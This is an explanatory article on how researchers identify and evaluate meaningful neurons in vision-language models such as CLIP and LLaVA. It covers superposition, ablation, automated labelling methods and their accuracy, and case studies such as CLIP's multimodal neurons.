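# How many neurons in vision-language models have clear meanings, and how much of the computation they explain

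## What is a neuron in a vision-language model, and when does it have a meaning?

A vision-language model is a neural network trained on images together with text. Such models match photographs to captions, answer questions about pictures and write descriptions of them. Like other neural networks, they contain many thousands of small units called neurons, each of which outputs one number for each part of an input. Training determines what each neuron responds to, and researchers have to examine the trained model to find out. Some neurons respond to something a person can name, such as a celebrity, a region or an emotion. Others respond to a mix of unrelated things, or to nothing anyone has identified. The number in each group depends on how one defines "neuron" and "meaning".

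### Two kinds of model

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into a vector (a list of numbers) in a shared space. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained the pair on 400 million images and their accompanying online text, as described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). Each training step used 32,768 image-text pairs and adjusted both encoders to turn each image's vector toward its own caption's vector and away from the vectors of the other captions in the batch. CLIP does not generate text, so to classify a photograph, a user encodes phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat" and picks the phrase whose vector is closest to the image's.

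A generative vision-language model writes text. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced one called LLaVA, which joins CLIP's image encoder to Vicuna, an existing language model, through a single matrix. The matrix converts the encoder's output into "visual tokens", vectors the same size as those the language model uses for words and pieces of words. Liu and colleagues first trained only the matrix, on 595,000 image-caption pairs, and then the matrix and the language model together, on 158,000 examples of instructions and answers. They never changed the image encoder, so its neurons are CLIP's own. The neurons in LLaVA's language model started out in a model trained only on text, which is why research on text-only language models is relevant here. According to *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?* (2026), newer models increasingly pair a pretrained language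 model with a vision encoder and a lightweight connecting module. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) treats LLaVA as the minimal template for this type of model.

### The path of an image

Most of these image encoders are Vision Transformers, which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. The encoder cuts the image into square patches. For example, a 224 × 224 pixel image cut into patches 14 pixels wide gives 16 × 16 = 256 patches. The encoder uses a matrix to turn each patch into a vector, then adds a code for the patch's position. It also includes one extra vector in the sequence, the class token, to gather information about the whole image.

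The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two steps. An attention step moves information between positions, so that a patch showing a wheel can take in something from a patch showing a windscreen. An MLP step (short for multilayer perceptron) then processes each position on its own. Neither step overwrites the vector. Each adds its result to what was there:

z′ = z + Attention(z)

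z″ = z′ + MLP(z′)

(The formulas leave out a rescaling before each step.) Researchers call the running sum the residual stream. The final vector equals the starting vector plus every contribution added to it, so one can measure how much any single part contributed. In CLIP, a last matrix converts the class token's final vector into the image's vector in the shared space. In LLaVA, the patch vectors instead go through the connecting matrix and enter the language model alongside the words of the prompt. The language model has its own residual stream, which it uses to predict the next word.

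Some versions of CLIP use an older kind of image encoder called a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image. In these versions, a neuron is one channel, which is the output of one filter over all positions. The 2021 study that made CLIP's neurons famous used a convolutional network.

### What a neuron computes

In a transformer the neurons sit inside the MLP step, which expands the vector to a greater width, applies a nonlinear function to each number separately, and shrinks the result back. Each number in the wide middle stage is the activation of one neuron. For a neuron with input weights w_in, a constant b and output weights w_out:

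activation: a = σ(w_in · z + b)

contribution to the residual stream: a × w_out

The product w_in · z is large when z points in roughly the direction of w_in. The neuron adds the bias b and applies the nonlinear function σ to the sum. The simplest choice of σ is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged; Vision Transformers use a smoother function called GELU. Suppose σ is ReLU, w_in = (1, −1), b = −0.5 and w_out = (0, 4). At a position where z = (2, 1), the sum is 0.5, and the neuron adds 0.5 · w_out = (0, 2) to the stream. Where z = (1, 2), the sum is −1.5, and the neuron adds nothing. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) describes this as detecting one direction and writing another.

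Their own subject is a variant that many current language models use, including the Llama family to which Vicuna belongs. A gated neuron has a third set of weights, w_gate, and multiplies two readings together:

a = Swish(w_gate · z) × (w_in · z)

Swish is another smooth function similar to ReLU. The second factor can be positive or negative, so a gated neuron can add its output direction to the stream on one input and subtract it on another. A label based only on the highest activations doesn't cover the inputs where the neuron's activation is negative.

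*Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2025) counts 352,256 neurons in the language part of the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA 1.5, with 11,008 in each of 32 layers. An image encoder of the size Dosovitskiy and colleagues call ViT-Large adds 98,304, with 4,096 in each of 24 layers. Xu and colleagues recorded a neuron's activation as the output of the activation function. Taken literally, this means that for a gated neuron they recorded only the Swish factor, not the whole product.

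Researchers study single neurons, rather than other directions in the vector, because of the nonlinear function. In the residual stream, the individual coordinates have no special role. We could rotate all the vectors, undo the rotation in the weights that read them, and have the same model with different coordinates. This doesn't work inside the MLP. ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). But if we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls coordinates that the nonlinear function singles out in this way a privileged basis. A privileged basis encourages concepts to line up with neurons during training, but doesn't guarantee it.

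### Three senses of "meaning"

People who say that a neuron "means" snow may be describing its response (which inputs raise its activation) or its effect (how it changes the model's output). They may instead be claiming that the neuron is predictable, meaning that someone who knows only the label "snow" could tell in advance which new images will activate it.

In an invented example, a neuron has an activation of 9 on 100 photographs of snow, 3 on another 900 photographs that have nothing in common, and zero on the remaining 9,000. Its strongest response is to snow, and a researcher who looks at the top 50 images will see only snow. But the label "snow" accounts for only 100 of the 1,000 photographs that activate the neuron, so predictability is poor. Setting the neuron's output weights to zero removes its effect without changing its response. Pointing those weights towards the word "ski"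 gives it an effect again, and the response still doesn't change, because nothing in the formula ties the input weights, w_in, to the output weights, w_out.

Trained models also contain such units. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a unit in a language model that is active mainly on sentences about business and finance but pushes the output towards the idea of war. Together, its inputs and its effect suggest a role in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would reveal alone. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a unit that makes the model produce words related to reputation when its activation is raised, although the inputs that activate it fit no simple description.

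Even when a neuron's response looks clear, its label may also predict that response poorly. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) took labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older text-only model, and tested 300 from the best-scoring 0.6%. When a text fitted the label, the neuron was active 64% of the time. When the neuron was active, the text fitted the label 50% of the time. They also tested the neurons' effect on the output by giving a neuron the activation it had on a different input and checking whether the model's answer changed to match. They found no evidence that the labelled neurons carried the labelled concepts to the output. The neurons may still have an effect, because several may carry the same concept and changing one may leave the answer intact. Still, the result shows that a good label for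 a neuron's response is not evidence about its effect.

A neuron is interpretable if a person can use one short concept to describe its activations and predict them on new inputs. Showing that the neuron also affects the model's output requires a separate test.

A polysemantic neuron responds to two or more unrelated concepts. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, give the example of a CLIP neuron that responds to both ships and cars. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, use a stricter definition, under which both concepts must activate the neuron strongly and interfering with it must change the model's behaviour on both. Having to interfere with every neuron to test this would make most counts of polysemantic neurons impractical.

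A multimodal neuron responds to the same concept shown as a picture and as text. The standard example, which OpenAI announced in 2021, is a CLIP neuron that responds to a photograph of a spider, to an image of the word "spider" and to the comic-book hero Spider-Man. The text in that example is part of an image, but in a generative model it can be actual text. Xu and colleagues show a neuron in LLaVA that is active both on the image patches containing doughnuts and on the word for them in the model's description. They automatically classify a neuron as multi-modal when enough visual tokens and enough text tokens activate it strongly, without checking that the concept is the same, though they report that it usually is. *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons* (2026) reports that such neurons can exist without training on pictures,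 and credits Schwettmann and colleagues with finding them in 2023 inside a frozen, text-only language model fitted with a vision encoder.

### Three concepts in two neurons

A model can also encode information that no single neuron represents. OpenAI's researchers noticed that CLIP could often identify photographs taken in San Francisco, and sometimes the neighbourhood, but they could not find a San Francisco neuron. They suspected that CLIP encoded this information as a direction (a weighted combination of neurons) or as some more complicated shape.

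Superposition is the leading explanation of how this could happen. The idea is that a layer stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several of them. Elhage and colleagues studied it in a very small network that squeezes a list of concept strengths x into a shorter list h and then tries to recover the original:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Suppose x holds three concepts, dog, piano and snow, and h holds two numbers. The concepts have directions in the plane 120 degrees apart, with dog at (1, 0), piano at (−0.5, 0.87) and snow at (−0.5, −0.87), and b is zero. To read a concept back, the network takes the dot product of h and that concept's direction and replaces a negative result with zero.

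| Image contains | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Recovered dog | Recovered piano | Recovered snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Piano | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Snow | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Dog and piano | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network recovers a single concept perfectly. A dog also registers as −0.5 on the piano and snow read-outs, which Elhage and colleagues call interference, but ReLU sets those negative values to zero without changing the dog read-out. When two concepts appear together, the network recovers each at half strength, and when all three appear, they cancel out. Whether this arrangement is worthwhile depends on how often concepts appear together. If each appears independently in 1% of images, two or more occur together in about 3 images out of 10,000. If each appears independently in half of all images,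 two or more occur together in half of them, and the network would do better to keep two concepts and drop the third.

The same trade-off appears in trained networks. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to store five concepts of unequal importance in two numbers. When all the concepts were always present, it stored only the two most important. When each concept was absent from 80% of inputs, it stored four, in opposite pairs, and at 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

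The second neuron in the table rises for pianos and falls for snow, and no short label covers both. The network still loses no information as long as concepts appear one at a time. The two stored numbers are neurons only in a loose sense, because this model applies its nonlinear function at the read-out. Their negative values are a smaller departure from real neurons, since gated neurons have them too. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how far the toy results carry over to real networks, and Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, because a network can develop them even when it has enough neurons for every concept.

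### Share of neurons and share of computation

Researchers test whether a neuron matters by ablating it, which means replacing its activation with a fixed value and seeing how the output changes. The fixed value is either zero or the neuron's average over many inputs, and the choice can matter a good deal. If a neuron's activation averages 3 and is 3.2 on a particular photograph, setting it to zero removes the full 3.2, most of which is typical across photographs, while setting it to the average removes only the 0.2 specific to this one. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) also note in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that zero may be a value the rest of the network has never received from that neuron.

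Ablation can understate how much a neuron contributes because of self-repair, the tendency of other parts of a network to compensate for a missing one. Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the activations of all the neurons in one late layer of a CLIP encoder with their averages, and the model still classified 52.3% of a standard set of photographs correctly. When they instead removed only those neurons' effect on the output through later attention layers, holding everything else fixed so that nothing could compensate, accuracy fell to 29.6%.

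Ablation lets us distinguish the share of neurons that have a clear meaning from the share of the computation those neurons carry, which are easy to confuse. Imagine a layer of 1,000 neurons that together raise the score for "dog" by 10 points on photographs of dogs. Suppose 50 of them are interpretable and each adds 0.16 points, while the other 950 add 2 points between them. Then 5% of the neurons have a clear meaning, and they supply 80% of the increase. In another layer with the same size and total effect, 600 neurons might be interpretable, each adding 0.002 points, while the other 400 add 8.8 points between them. In that layer, 60% of the neurons have a clear meaning, and they supply 12% of the increase.

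In a real network the contributions do not add up so neatly, since some are negative and later layers react to what earlier ones do. Researchers therefore often measure a whole group at once. They keep the group, ablate everything else, and compute its faithfulness:

faithfulness = (score with only the group − score with everything ablated) ÷ (score of the full model − score with everything ablated)

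If ablating everything brings the score to zero, the figure for the 50 neurons in the first layer is (8 − 0) ÷ (10 − 0) = 0.8. This figure applies only to the task and inputs used to measure it. Gandelsman and colleagues found that a typical CLIP neuron has a significant effect, along the route they studied, on fewer than 2% of images, so a neuron with a negligible average effect may be decisive for a few images.

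Arora and colleagues studied one narrow skill in the text-only model Llama 3.1 8B, making a verb agree with its subject ("the parents are", "the parent is"). About 200 of the roughly 459,000 neurons in the model's MLP layers, less than 0.05%, gave almost perfect faithfulness. The researchers chose those neurons for their estimated influence on the verb, without checking whether a person could say what any of them represented.

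## How do researchers work out what a neuron responds to?

Researchers usually begin with a neuron's top-activating examples. They run a dataset through the model, record the neuron's activation on every input, and look at the inputs with the highest values. Xu and colleagues did this for LLaVA's language model with 23,000 images and their descriptions, and kept the top 50 for each neuron. Because a neuron has a separate activation for every patch of an image, researchers must combine these into one score to rank the images. Averaging over patches favours images filled by the concept the neuron responds to, while taking the maximum also finds images where the concept takes up only a small area.

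The top images are a good source of guesses about what a neuron responds to, but they are much less useful for choosing between those guesses, because some things tend to appear together in photographs. If all the top images show a bird on a branch, the neuron may respond to birds, to branches or only to the combination. The top images also can't include a concept that is missing from the dataset, and they don't show what activates the neuron more weakly.

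### Making an image to order

Feature visualisation, also called activation maximisation, does without the dataset. It starts from an image of random noise, calculates how a small change to each pixel would change the neuron's activation, and adjusts every pixel in the direction that raises it. It then repeats the step many times:

x ← x + η ∇a(x)

Here x is the image, a(x) is the neuron's activation on it, ∇a(x) lists each pixel's effect on that activation, and η sets the size of the step. Researchers usually add a penalty for noisy images because the result otherwise tends to look like static. According to Barez and colleagues, a series of such studies that began in 2017 in the journal *Distill* made the case that neural networks contain features people can understand.

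Optimising an image to activate a neuron tests what causes the activation, which ranking photographs doesn't do. A branch, for example, will tend to appear in the optimised image only if it raises the activation. However, the image shows an extreme that may resemble no real photograph, and for a polysemantic neuron it may show one concept and miss the others. Ji, Hu and colleagues note in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) that someone typically has to inspect the images to decide what they show, which is impractical for a model the size of LLaVA.

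### Matching against a list of concepts

Network Dissection, which David Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, automates the labelling with a dataset called Broden, in which annotators have marked the pixels belonging to each concept. The method keeps the pixels where a neuron's activation is above a high threshold and compares them with the pixels marked for each concept, using a measure called intersection over union:

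IoU = pixels that are both active and marked ÷ pixels that are active, marked or both

Suppose a neuron is active on 400 pixels, annotators marked 500 pixels as "lamp", and 300 pixels are in both groups. The IoU is 300 ÷ (400 + 500 − 300) = 0.5. It falls when the neuron is active outside the lamps or inactive on parts of them. Researchers label the neuron with the concept that has the highest IoU, but they can only choose among concepts that annotators marked, about 1,200 in the version Ji and colleagues used.

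CLIP-Dissect (2023) needs only unannotated images and a list of words to label a neuron. CLIP scores how similar each word is to each image, and the neuron is labelled with the word whose scores across the images best match its activations. Researchers can add a concept by adding a word to the list. However, the label depends on what CLIP can recognise, which is awkward if the neuron being studied belongs to CLIP. The scores also apply to whole images, so it is hard to tell whether a neuron responds to a bird or to the branch it is sitting on.

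Other methods let a model write the description freely. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describes two of them. MILAN writes a description tied as closely as possible to the image regions that activate the neuron. MAIA is an agent built on GPT-4V, with tools for finding top-activating images, generating new ones and editing them. For example, it can remove a bird from a picture of a branch and measure the neuron's activation again. On artificial neurons whose function the researchers had chosen, human judges clearly preferred MAIA's descriptions to MILAN's, and slightly preferred them to descriptions by people with the same tools.

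### Explain, simulate and score

The most influential procedure comes from work on text. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to describe neurons in GPT-2 XL, in three steps:

1. **Explain.** They ran 50,000 texts through GPT-2 XL and took the 20 that activated the neuron most. GPT-4 received these texts with the activations and wrote a short description.
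2. **Simulate.** GPT-4 then received the description and other texts, without the activations, and predicted the neuron's activation on each word or piece of a word, on a scale from 0 to 10.
3. **Score.** They calculated the Pearson correlation between the predicted and the real activations. This is the explanation score.

If x stands for the real activations, y for the predicted ones, and x̄ and ȳ for their averages, the score is:

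r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) ÷ √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

It equals 1 when the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the real activations, and 0 when there is no linear relationship. Here is an invented case, for the description "words for snow and similar weather":

| Word | Real activation | Predicted activation |
|---|---|---|
| snow | 9 | 8 |
| sleet | 5 | 8 |
| white | 1 | 0 |
| winter | 0 | 4 |
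| the | 0 | 0 |

The real activations average 3 and the predictions average 4. Subtracting the averages gives (6, 2, −2, −3, −3) and (4, 4, −4, 0, −4). Multiplying the pairs and adding the products gives 24 + 8 + 8 + 0 + 12 = 52. The squares in each list add up to 62 and 64, so the correlation is r = 52 ÷ √(62 × 64) ≈ 0.83. Halving every prediction would leave the score unchanged, because correlation doesn't depend on scale.

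The score covers only the neuron's response, not its effect. OpenAI's summary of the work gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops, which might be preparing a capital letter or counting sentences. Bills and colleagues had a second score for this. They replaced the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones and measured how far the model's output probabilities moved (D_sim), then did the same with the neuron's average activation (D_avg):

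ablation score = 1 − D_sim ÷ D_avg

A description that perfectly reproduces the neuron's effect scores 1, and one that does no better than the average scores 0. This score took a lot of computation, so the researchers mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

Huang and colleagues reported that about 1,700 of the 307,200 neurons had descriptions scoring at least 0.8. The others are not necessarily all meaningless, because a low score can also result from a poor description. OpenAI reported that GPT-4's descriptions were worse than those people wrote. The simulator may also have made poor use of a good description. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, see the same problem with high scores, which may partly reflect the simulator's ability to spot patterns.

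### From words to image patches

Xu and colleagues adapted the procedure to LLaVA, with GPT-4o as the explainer. For text, they could list each token with its activation, but GPT-4o doesn't divide images into the same patches as LLaVA. They therefore masked the images so that the more strongly a patch activated the neuron, the more visible it was. The images that most strongly activated one neuron all showed indoor scenes. GPT-4o described this neuron as responding to indoor settings or rooms when given the unmasked images, but to "things related to lamps" when given the masked ones.

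GPT-4o failed as a simulator for images because it could not locate objects precisely enough. Xu and colleagues instead used Grounded SAM 2, a segmentation model that outlines whatever in an image matches a given phrase. Patches inside the outline get a predicted activation of 1 and all others get 0, and the score is again the Pearson correlation. For multimodal neurons, they averaged separate scores for image patches and text.

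An all-or-nothing prediction limits the score. If five patches have real activations of 9, 5, 1, 0 and 0, the best possible outline covers exactly the first two, and its correlation is 0.93. A segmentation model is also better suited to "lamp" than to a description such as "people interacting with objects". On the other hand, the scores may be too high because Xu and colleagues took both the images for writing the descriptions and the separate images for scoring them from each neuron's top 20. This test can show that a neuron picks out the lamp within those images, but not whether most lamps leave it inactive. The average scores were nonetheless low, between 0.16 and 0.24 depending on the type of neuron.

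### Describing a feature by steering

Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, start from the other end: they activate a feature artificially and ask the model what it sees. They worked with two generative vision-language models, Gemma 3 and InternVL3. Their units were not single neurons but the features of a sparse autoencoder, an added network that re-expresses a layer's activations as a few active features from a large learned set. Each feature has a direction d in the image encoder's residual stream. The researchers gave the model a plain white image and, at one layer, changed the vector z at every position:

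z′ = z + αd

The number α sets the strength of the steering. They then prompted the language model to describe the highlighted element in the image and used its one-sentence answer as the feature's description. This takes one run of the model per feature and no dataset. They also tried a combined method, which applies the same steering while the model processes the feature's top five images.

To compare the methods, they had an image generator draw each description and measured how strongly the drawings activated the feature. They also calculated how often a drawing activated it more than a random photograph did, where 50% is chance. For 1,000 features in a middle layer of Gemma 3's encoder, the results were:

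| Source of the description | Overlap with active regions (IoU) | Drawing beats random photograph | Average activation on drawings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering alone | 0.204 | 69% | 0.353 |
| Top images, masked | 0.206 | 74% | 0.365 |
| Both combined | 0.209 | 81% | 0.518 |
| Steering with a random direction | 0.149 | 44% | 0.008 |

The random direction serves as a control, because a language model will often describe something even when there is nothing to see. When given the white image without steering, the largest Gemma 3 model described a bird in flight, while two smaller ones correctly reported a blank image. The near-zero activation in the last row shows that the real descriptions depend on the feature, not just the prompt. Steering descriptions improved as the language model grew from 4 to 27 billion parameters.

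Steering alone did slightly worse than top images, but the two methods make different mistakes. Ferrando and colleagues looked at the 300 features on which the methods' IoU scores differed most. In InternVL3, steering described 125 features as background, such as branches, that the top-image method described as an animal when a heatmap highlighted the active regions. The number fell to 19 when they masked out everything outside those regions. Because they chose features on which the methods disagreed, we can't infer from these figures how common the error is among all features. Still, masking seems an easy way to protect against the bird-and-branch problem. The top-image description tended to score better when the two methods gave similar descriptions, so agreement is some evidence that a description is right.

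Researchers could apply the same technique to a neuron by adding its output weights, w_out, to the stream. The answer would describe the neuron's effect, not what it responds to.

### How accurate are the descriptions?

A description of a neuron can be too broad or too narrow, and many tests detect only one of these errors. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates this with an imaginary neuron that activates on pets and is tested on six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

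| Description | Activating pictures that fit it (recall) | Fitting pictures that activate the neuron (precision) | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 67% | 100% | 0.67 |
| Cat | 33% | 100% | 0.33 |
| Pet | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Animal | 100% | 50% | 0.5 |

Many researchers have checked a neuron's description by showing people the images that activate it most and asking whether the description fits. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) points out that this measures only recall, the share of activating images that fit the description. If a neuron responds to pets, the description "animal" gets perfect recall even though it is too broad. Precision, the share of images fitting the description that activate the neuron, isn't enough either, because "dog" would score perfectly for the same neuron despite being too narrow. The paper instead recommends measuring the correlation between the neuron's activation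 and whether the description fits, across all inputs.

Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 such measures by removing half of a concept's correct labels at random, or adding as many false labels as there were true ones, and checking whether the score fell. Only five measures passed, including IoU and Pearson correlation, and correlation passed only when inputs were sampled uniformly from the dataset. Bills and colleagues had often scored descriptions on a mixture of top-activating and random texts, because most neurons are active so rarely that a random sample may contain hardly any activity. With that mixture, adding false labels lowered the correlation score for only 60% of neurons, compared with 99.9% with uniform sampling.

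Huang and colleagues show how a wrong description can score highly, using a neuron that activates only on "2000" and a description that reads "2000 and 2001". The score is based on ten texts, five top-activating and five random. If one text in a thousand contains "2001", there is a 0.5% chance that any of the five random texts will expose the error. The description will therefore almost always get a perfect score, although the neuron doesn't respond to half of what it covers. In GPT-2 XL, they found that even descriptions scoring at least 0.8 were often wrong. One neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. Among these high-scoring descriptions, a higher score did not go with greater accuracy (the correlation was −0.1).

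They also used the descriptions to choose neurons to intervene on, in tasks such as naming a country's capital. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their descriptions had about as much effect as randomly chosen ones. Neurons whose activations tracked the relevant words had a far larger effect, so relevant neurons existed but choosing by description missed them.

In a newer test, Ji and colleagues gave each label to an image generator and measured what share of the resulting pictures activated the neuron more strongly than 99% of ordinary photographs did. In ResNet-50, a convolutional image classifier, the share was 45% for labels from Network Dissection, 46% for MILAN and 55–58% for CLIP-Dissect. Random photographs would score 1%, so the labels are clearly informative, but around half the pictures generated from them don't strongly activate the neuron. Ji and colleagues' own method, SIEVE, groups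 the images that most activate a neuron into clusters, labels each cluster separately, and discards labels that do badly in this same test. It scored 86%, but the fairer comparison is its 73% without the discarding. Both figures also benefit from excluding neurons whose strongest activations are barely above their usual level.

This test is also limited, because it measures only precision. The description "dog" would get a perfect score for the pet neuron, even though the neuron also responds to other pets. Oikarinen and colleagues warn that tests based on generated images favour descriptions that are too narrow, and the steering results above come partly from such tests.

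A label may also depend on which images the researchers used. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proposes repeating the labelling on many resampled versions of the dataset. Each neuron then gets a set of candidate concepts, with a guaranteed minimum probability that the set includes the right one. If the set is large, the data don't support a single label.

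Manual checking may not solve the problem. The supplement to *Beyond Top Activations* (2026) reports that its paid online raters often made mistakes. In *Automating interpretability with agents*, 38% of 50 automatic descriptions of sparse-autoencoder features in a text-only model failed a manual check because they were too broad, too narrow, false or unreadable. An agent that could run its own experiments only matched the standard method's scores, and human experts scored lower than both. The scores are imperfect, though, so the experts' descriptions may not have been worse.

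Part of the difficulty comes from describing a neuron in one short phrase. *NeuronScope* (2026), a method for describing polysemantic neurons in language models, is based on the observation that forcing a single description on such a neuron produces vague generalisations. Huang and colleagues found the words "related to" in more than 30% of the descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons. One description, "mentions of pizza and related food items", doesn't make clear whether the neuron should activate on "mozzarella" or "lasagne".

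## Which concepts have been found in single neurons?

Automatic descriptions of neurons are often wrong, but researchers have also examined a few neurons by hand, in far more detail. The best-known examples come from CLIP. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) studied the last convolutional layer of the image encoder in four versions of the model. For each neuron, the researchers looked at feature visualisations, the images that activated it most, and the English words that activated it most when shown as pictures of text.

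Goh and colleagues noticed a similarity between CLIP and the brain. In 2005, neuroscientists had reported human brain cells that responded to one celebrity, such as Halle Berry, in photographs, drawings and as a written name. CLIP's Spider-Man neuron similarly responds to photographs and drawings of the hero and to the written word "spider". By contrast, a person-detecting neuron in Inception v1, an older image classifier, responds to photographs of faces but hardly at all to drawings of faces or to text. Goh and colleagues didn't find a CLIP neuron for Jennifer Aniston, another celebrity from the brain study, but a neuron for the television series "Friends" responds to her.

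They sorted the neurons into families by hand. These are some of them:

| Family | What the neurons respond to |
|---|---|
| People | A public figure's face, name and symbols. The Jesus neuron responds to crosses, paintings of him and his written name. |
| Regions | Place names, architecture, clothing and wildlife, and often the right part of an unlabelled world map |
| Emotions | Facial expressions, body language and words. The happiness neuron responds to smiles and to "joy". |
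| Art styles | Ways of drawing, rendering or photographing an image |
| Counting | Several copies of the same person or thing, depending on how many there are |
| Colours | A colour and words linked to it. The yellow neuron responds to "banana" and "lemon". |
| Typography | Strings of letters, such as "-ing", in different sizes and at different angles |

One large group of neurons responds to geographic regions. Goh and colleagues estimated that this group makes up about 4% of the neurons, or as many as 8% on a looser definition. The regions differ between versions of CLIP. For example, every version has a neuron for Australia, but some have none for the United Kingdom and seem to cover it with one for Europe.

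### The Trump neuron

Donald Trump is the only person for whom Goh and colleagues found a neuron in every version of the model. The neuron responds to photographs, caricatures and effigies of him, and to "Make America Great Again" hats. To test whether the label "Donald Trump" also fits its weaker responses, they divided its whole range of activations into equal bands and sampled about 650 images across them. A researcher then sorted the images into categories without seeing the activations.

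An activation has no natural unit, so they measured it in standard deviations, which describe how much the neuron's activation typically varies from image to image. Over 90% of the images that activated the neuron by more than 30 standard deviations were related to Trump.

This figure is the neuron's precision at the top of its activation range. It doesn't measure recall, because any photographs of Trump that barely activate the neuron would be lost among the vast number of other images with activations near zero. As a partial check, the researchers searched the internet for photographs of eleven people giving speeches. Photographs of Trump activated the neuron most, and those of close associates such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon activated it more weakly. The neuron's responses generally matched the researchers' intuitions about how closely each person is associated with Trump.

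The original sample contained only four images related to black or gay rights, but the neuron's value was strongly negative for all four. The researchers therefore collected 20 more from an image search, and these fell roughly 3 to 6 standard deviations below zero. These values come from before the ReLU step. They help show what the neuron measures, but they don't affect later layers because ReLU turns them into zero.

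### Topics and combinations

Goh and colleagues interpret such neurons as detectors of topics. A Barack Obama neuron also responds to Michelle Obama, and a morning neuron to pictures of breakfast. They therefore differ from neuroscience's hypothetical "grandmother neuron", which responds very specifically to one person or thing. A one-word label is also too narrow for many of their weaker activations. "Trump" describes the Trump neuron's strongest responses well, but its weaker response to Mike Pence fits only a broader description such as "Trump and his political circle".

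The neurons' associations come from online images and captions, and they include the prejudices found there. One neuron responds to images of the words "terrorism" and "attack", and also to "Islam" and "Muslim". Another links illegal immigration with Latin America.

Most of the people CLIP recognises have no neuron of their own. The model represents them with combinations of neurons, which often have related meanings, so the Trump neuron also helps to represent Pence. Emotions work in a similar way. English has many more words for emotions than CLIP has emotion neurons, so Goh and colleagues calculated which image neurons contribute most to a match with phrases such as "I am feeling bored". After some cleaning up by hand, they got sums such as these:

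bored = relaxed + grumpy

surprised = celebration + shock

They tested this by giving CLIP a blank image, raising the activation of the main neuron in each sum, and checking the score for the emotion word. The score rose each time, which is good evidence that these neurons affect the output, but the test doesn't show how much they contribute when CLIP processes a real photograph.

The researchers also used what they had learned about the neurons to predict CLIP's mistakes. One neuron responds to waste containers and to the word "trash", which suggests that writing "trash" on a photograph might make CLIP see a waste container. The researchers wrote the word in eight places on each of 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection for testing image classifiers. A classifier built on CLIP's neurons then chose "waste container" for 95.4% of them. Writing "meow" produced "Siamese cat"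 46.5% of the time, and dollar signs produced "piggy bank" 36.4% of the time. Knowing what the neurons respond to clearly helped predict CLIP's mistakes, but the added text must have affected many neurons at once, so the success rates don't measure the effect of any one of them.

### Neurons that turn images into words

The language part of a generative model often starts out with no experience of images. Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) studied an extreme case in *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*. Their model used a single matrix to connect an image encoder trained only on images to GPT-J, a language model trained only on text. The matrix was trained on captioned pictures while the encoder and GPT-J stayed unchanged.

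The translation of images into words seems to happen inside GPT-J, not in the matrix before it. To test this, the researchers looked up the words closest to each visual token. For a photograph of a snowboarder, these included "Nelson", "vanilla" and "Heritage". Across 1,000 images, the closest words matched the picture no better than words chosen with random vectors.

To find the neurons responsible, they had the model write a caption and took its first noun, such as "horse". They then estimated each neuron's contribution to that word:

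contribution ≈ neuron's output × change in the word's score per unit of output

If a neuron's output is 3 and each unit of output adds 0.2 to the score for "horse", its estimated contribution is 0.6. This approximates the effect of ablating the neuron, and one calculation gives the estimates for every neuron in the model.

They labeled each neuron by the words that its output weights, w_out, make more likely. One neuron in layer 14 activates on the parts of an image that show a horse, and it makes "horses", "racing", "ponies" and "ridden" more likely. GPT-J had never been trained on images, so it must have learned the link between this neuron and those words from text. The matrix learned to turn a picture of a horse into a vector that activates this neuron.

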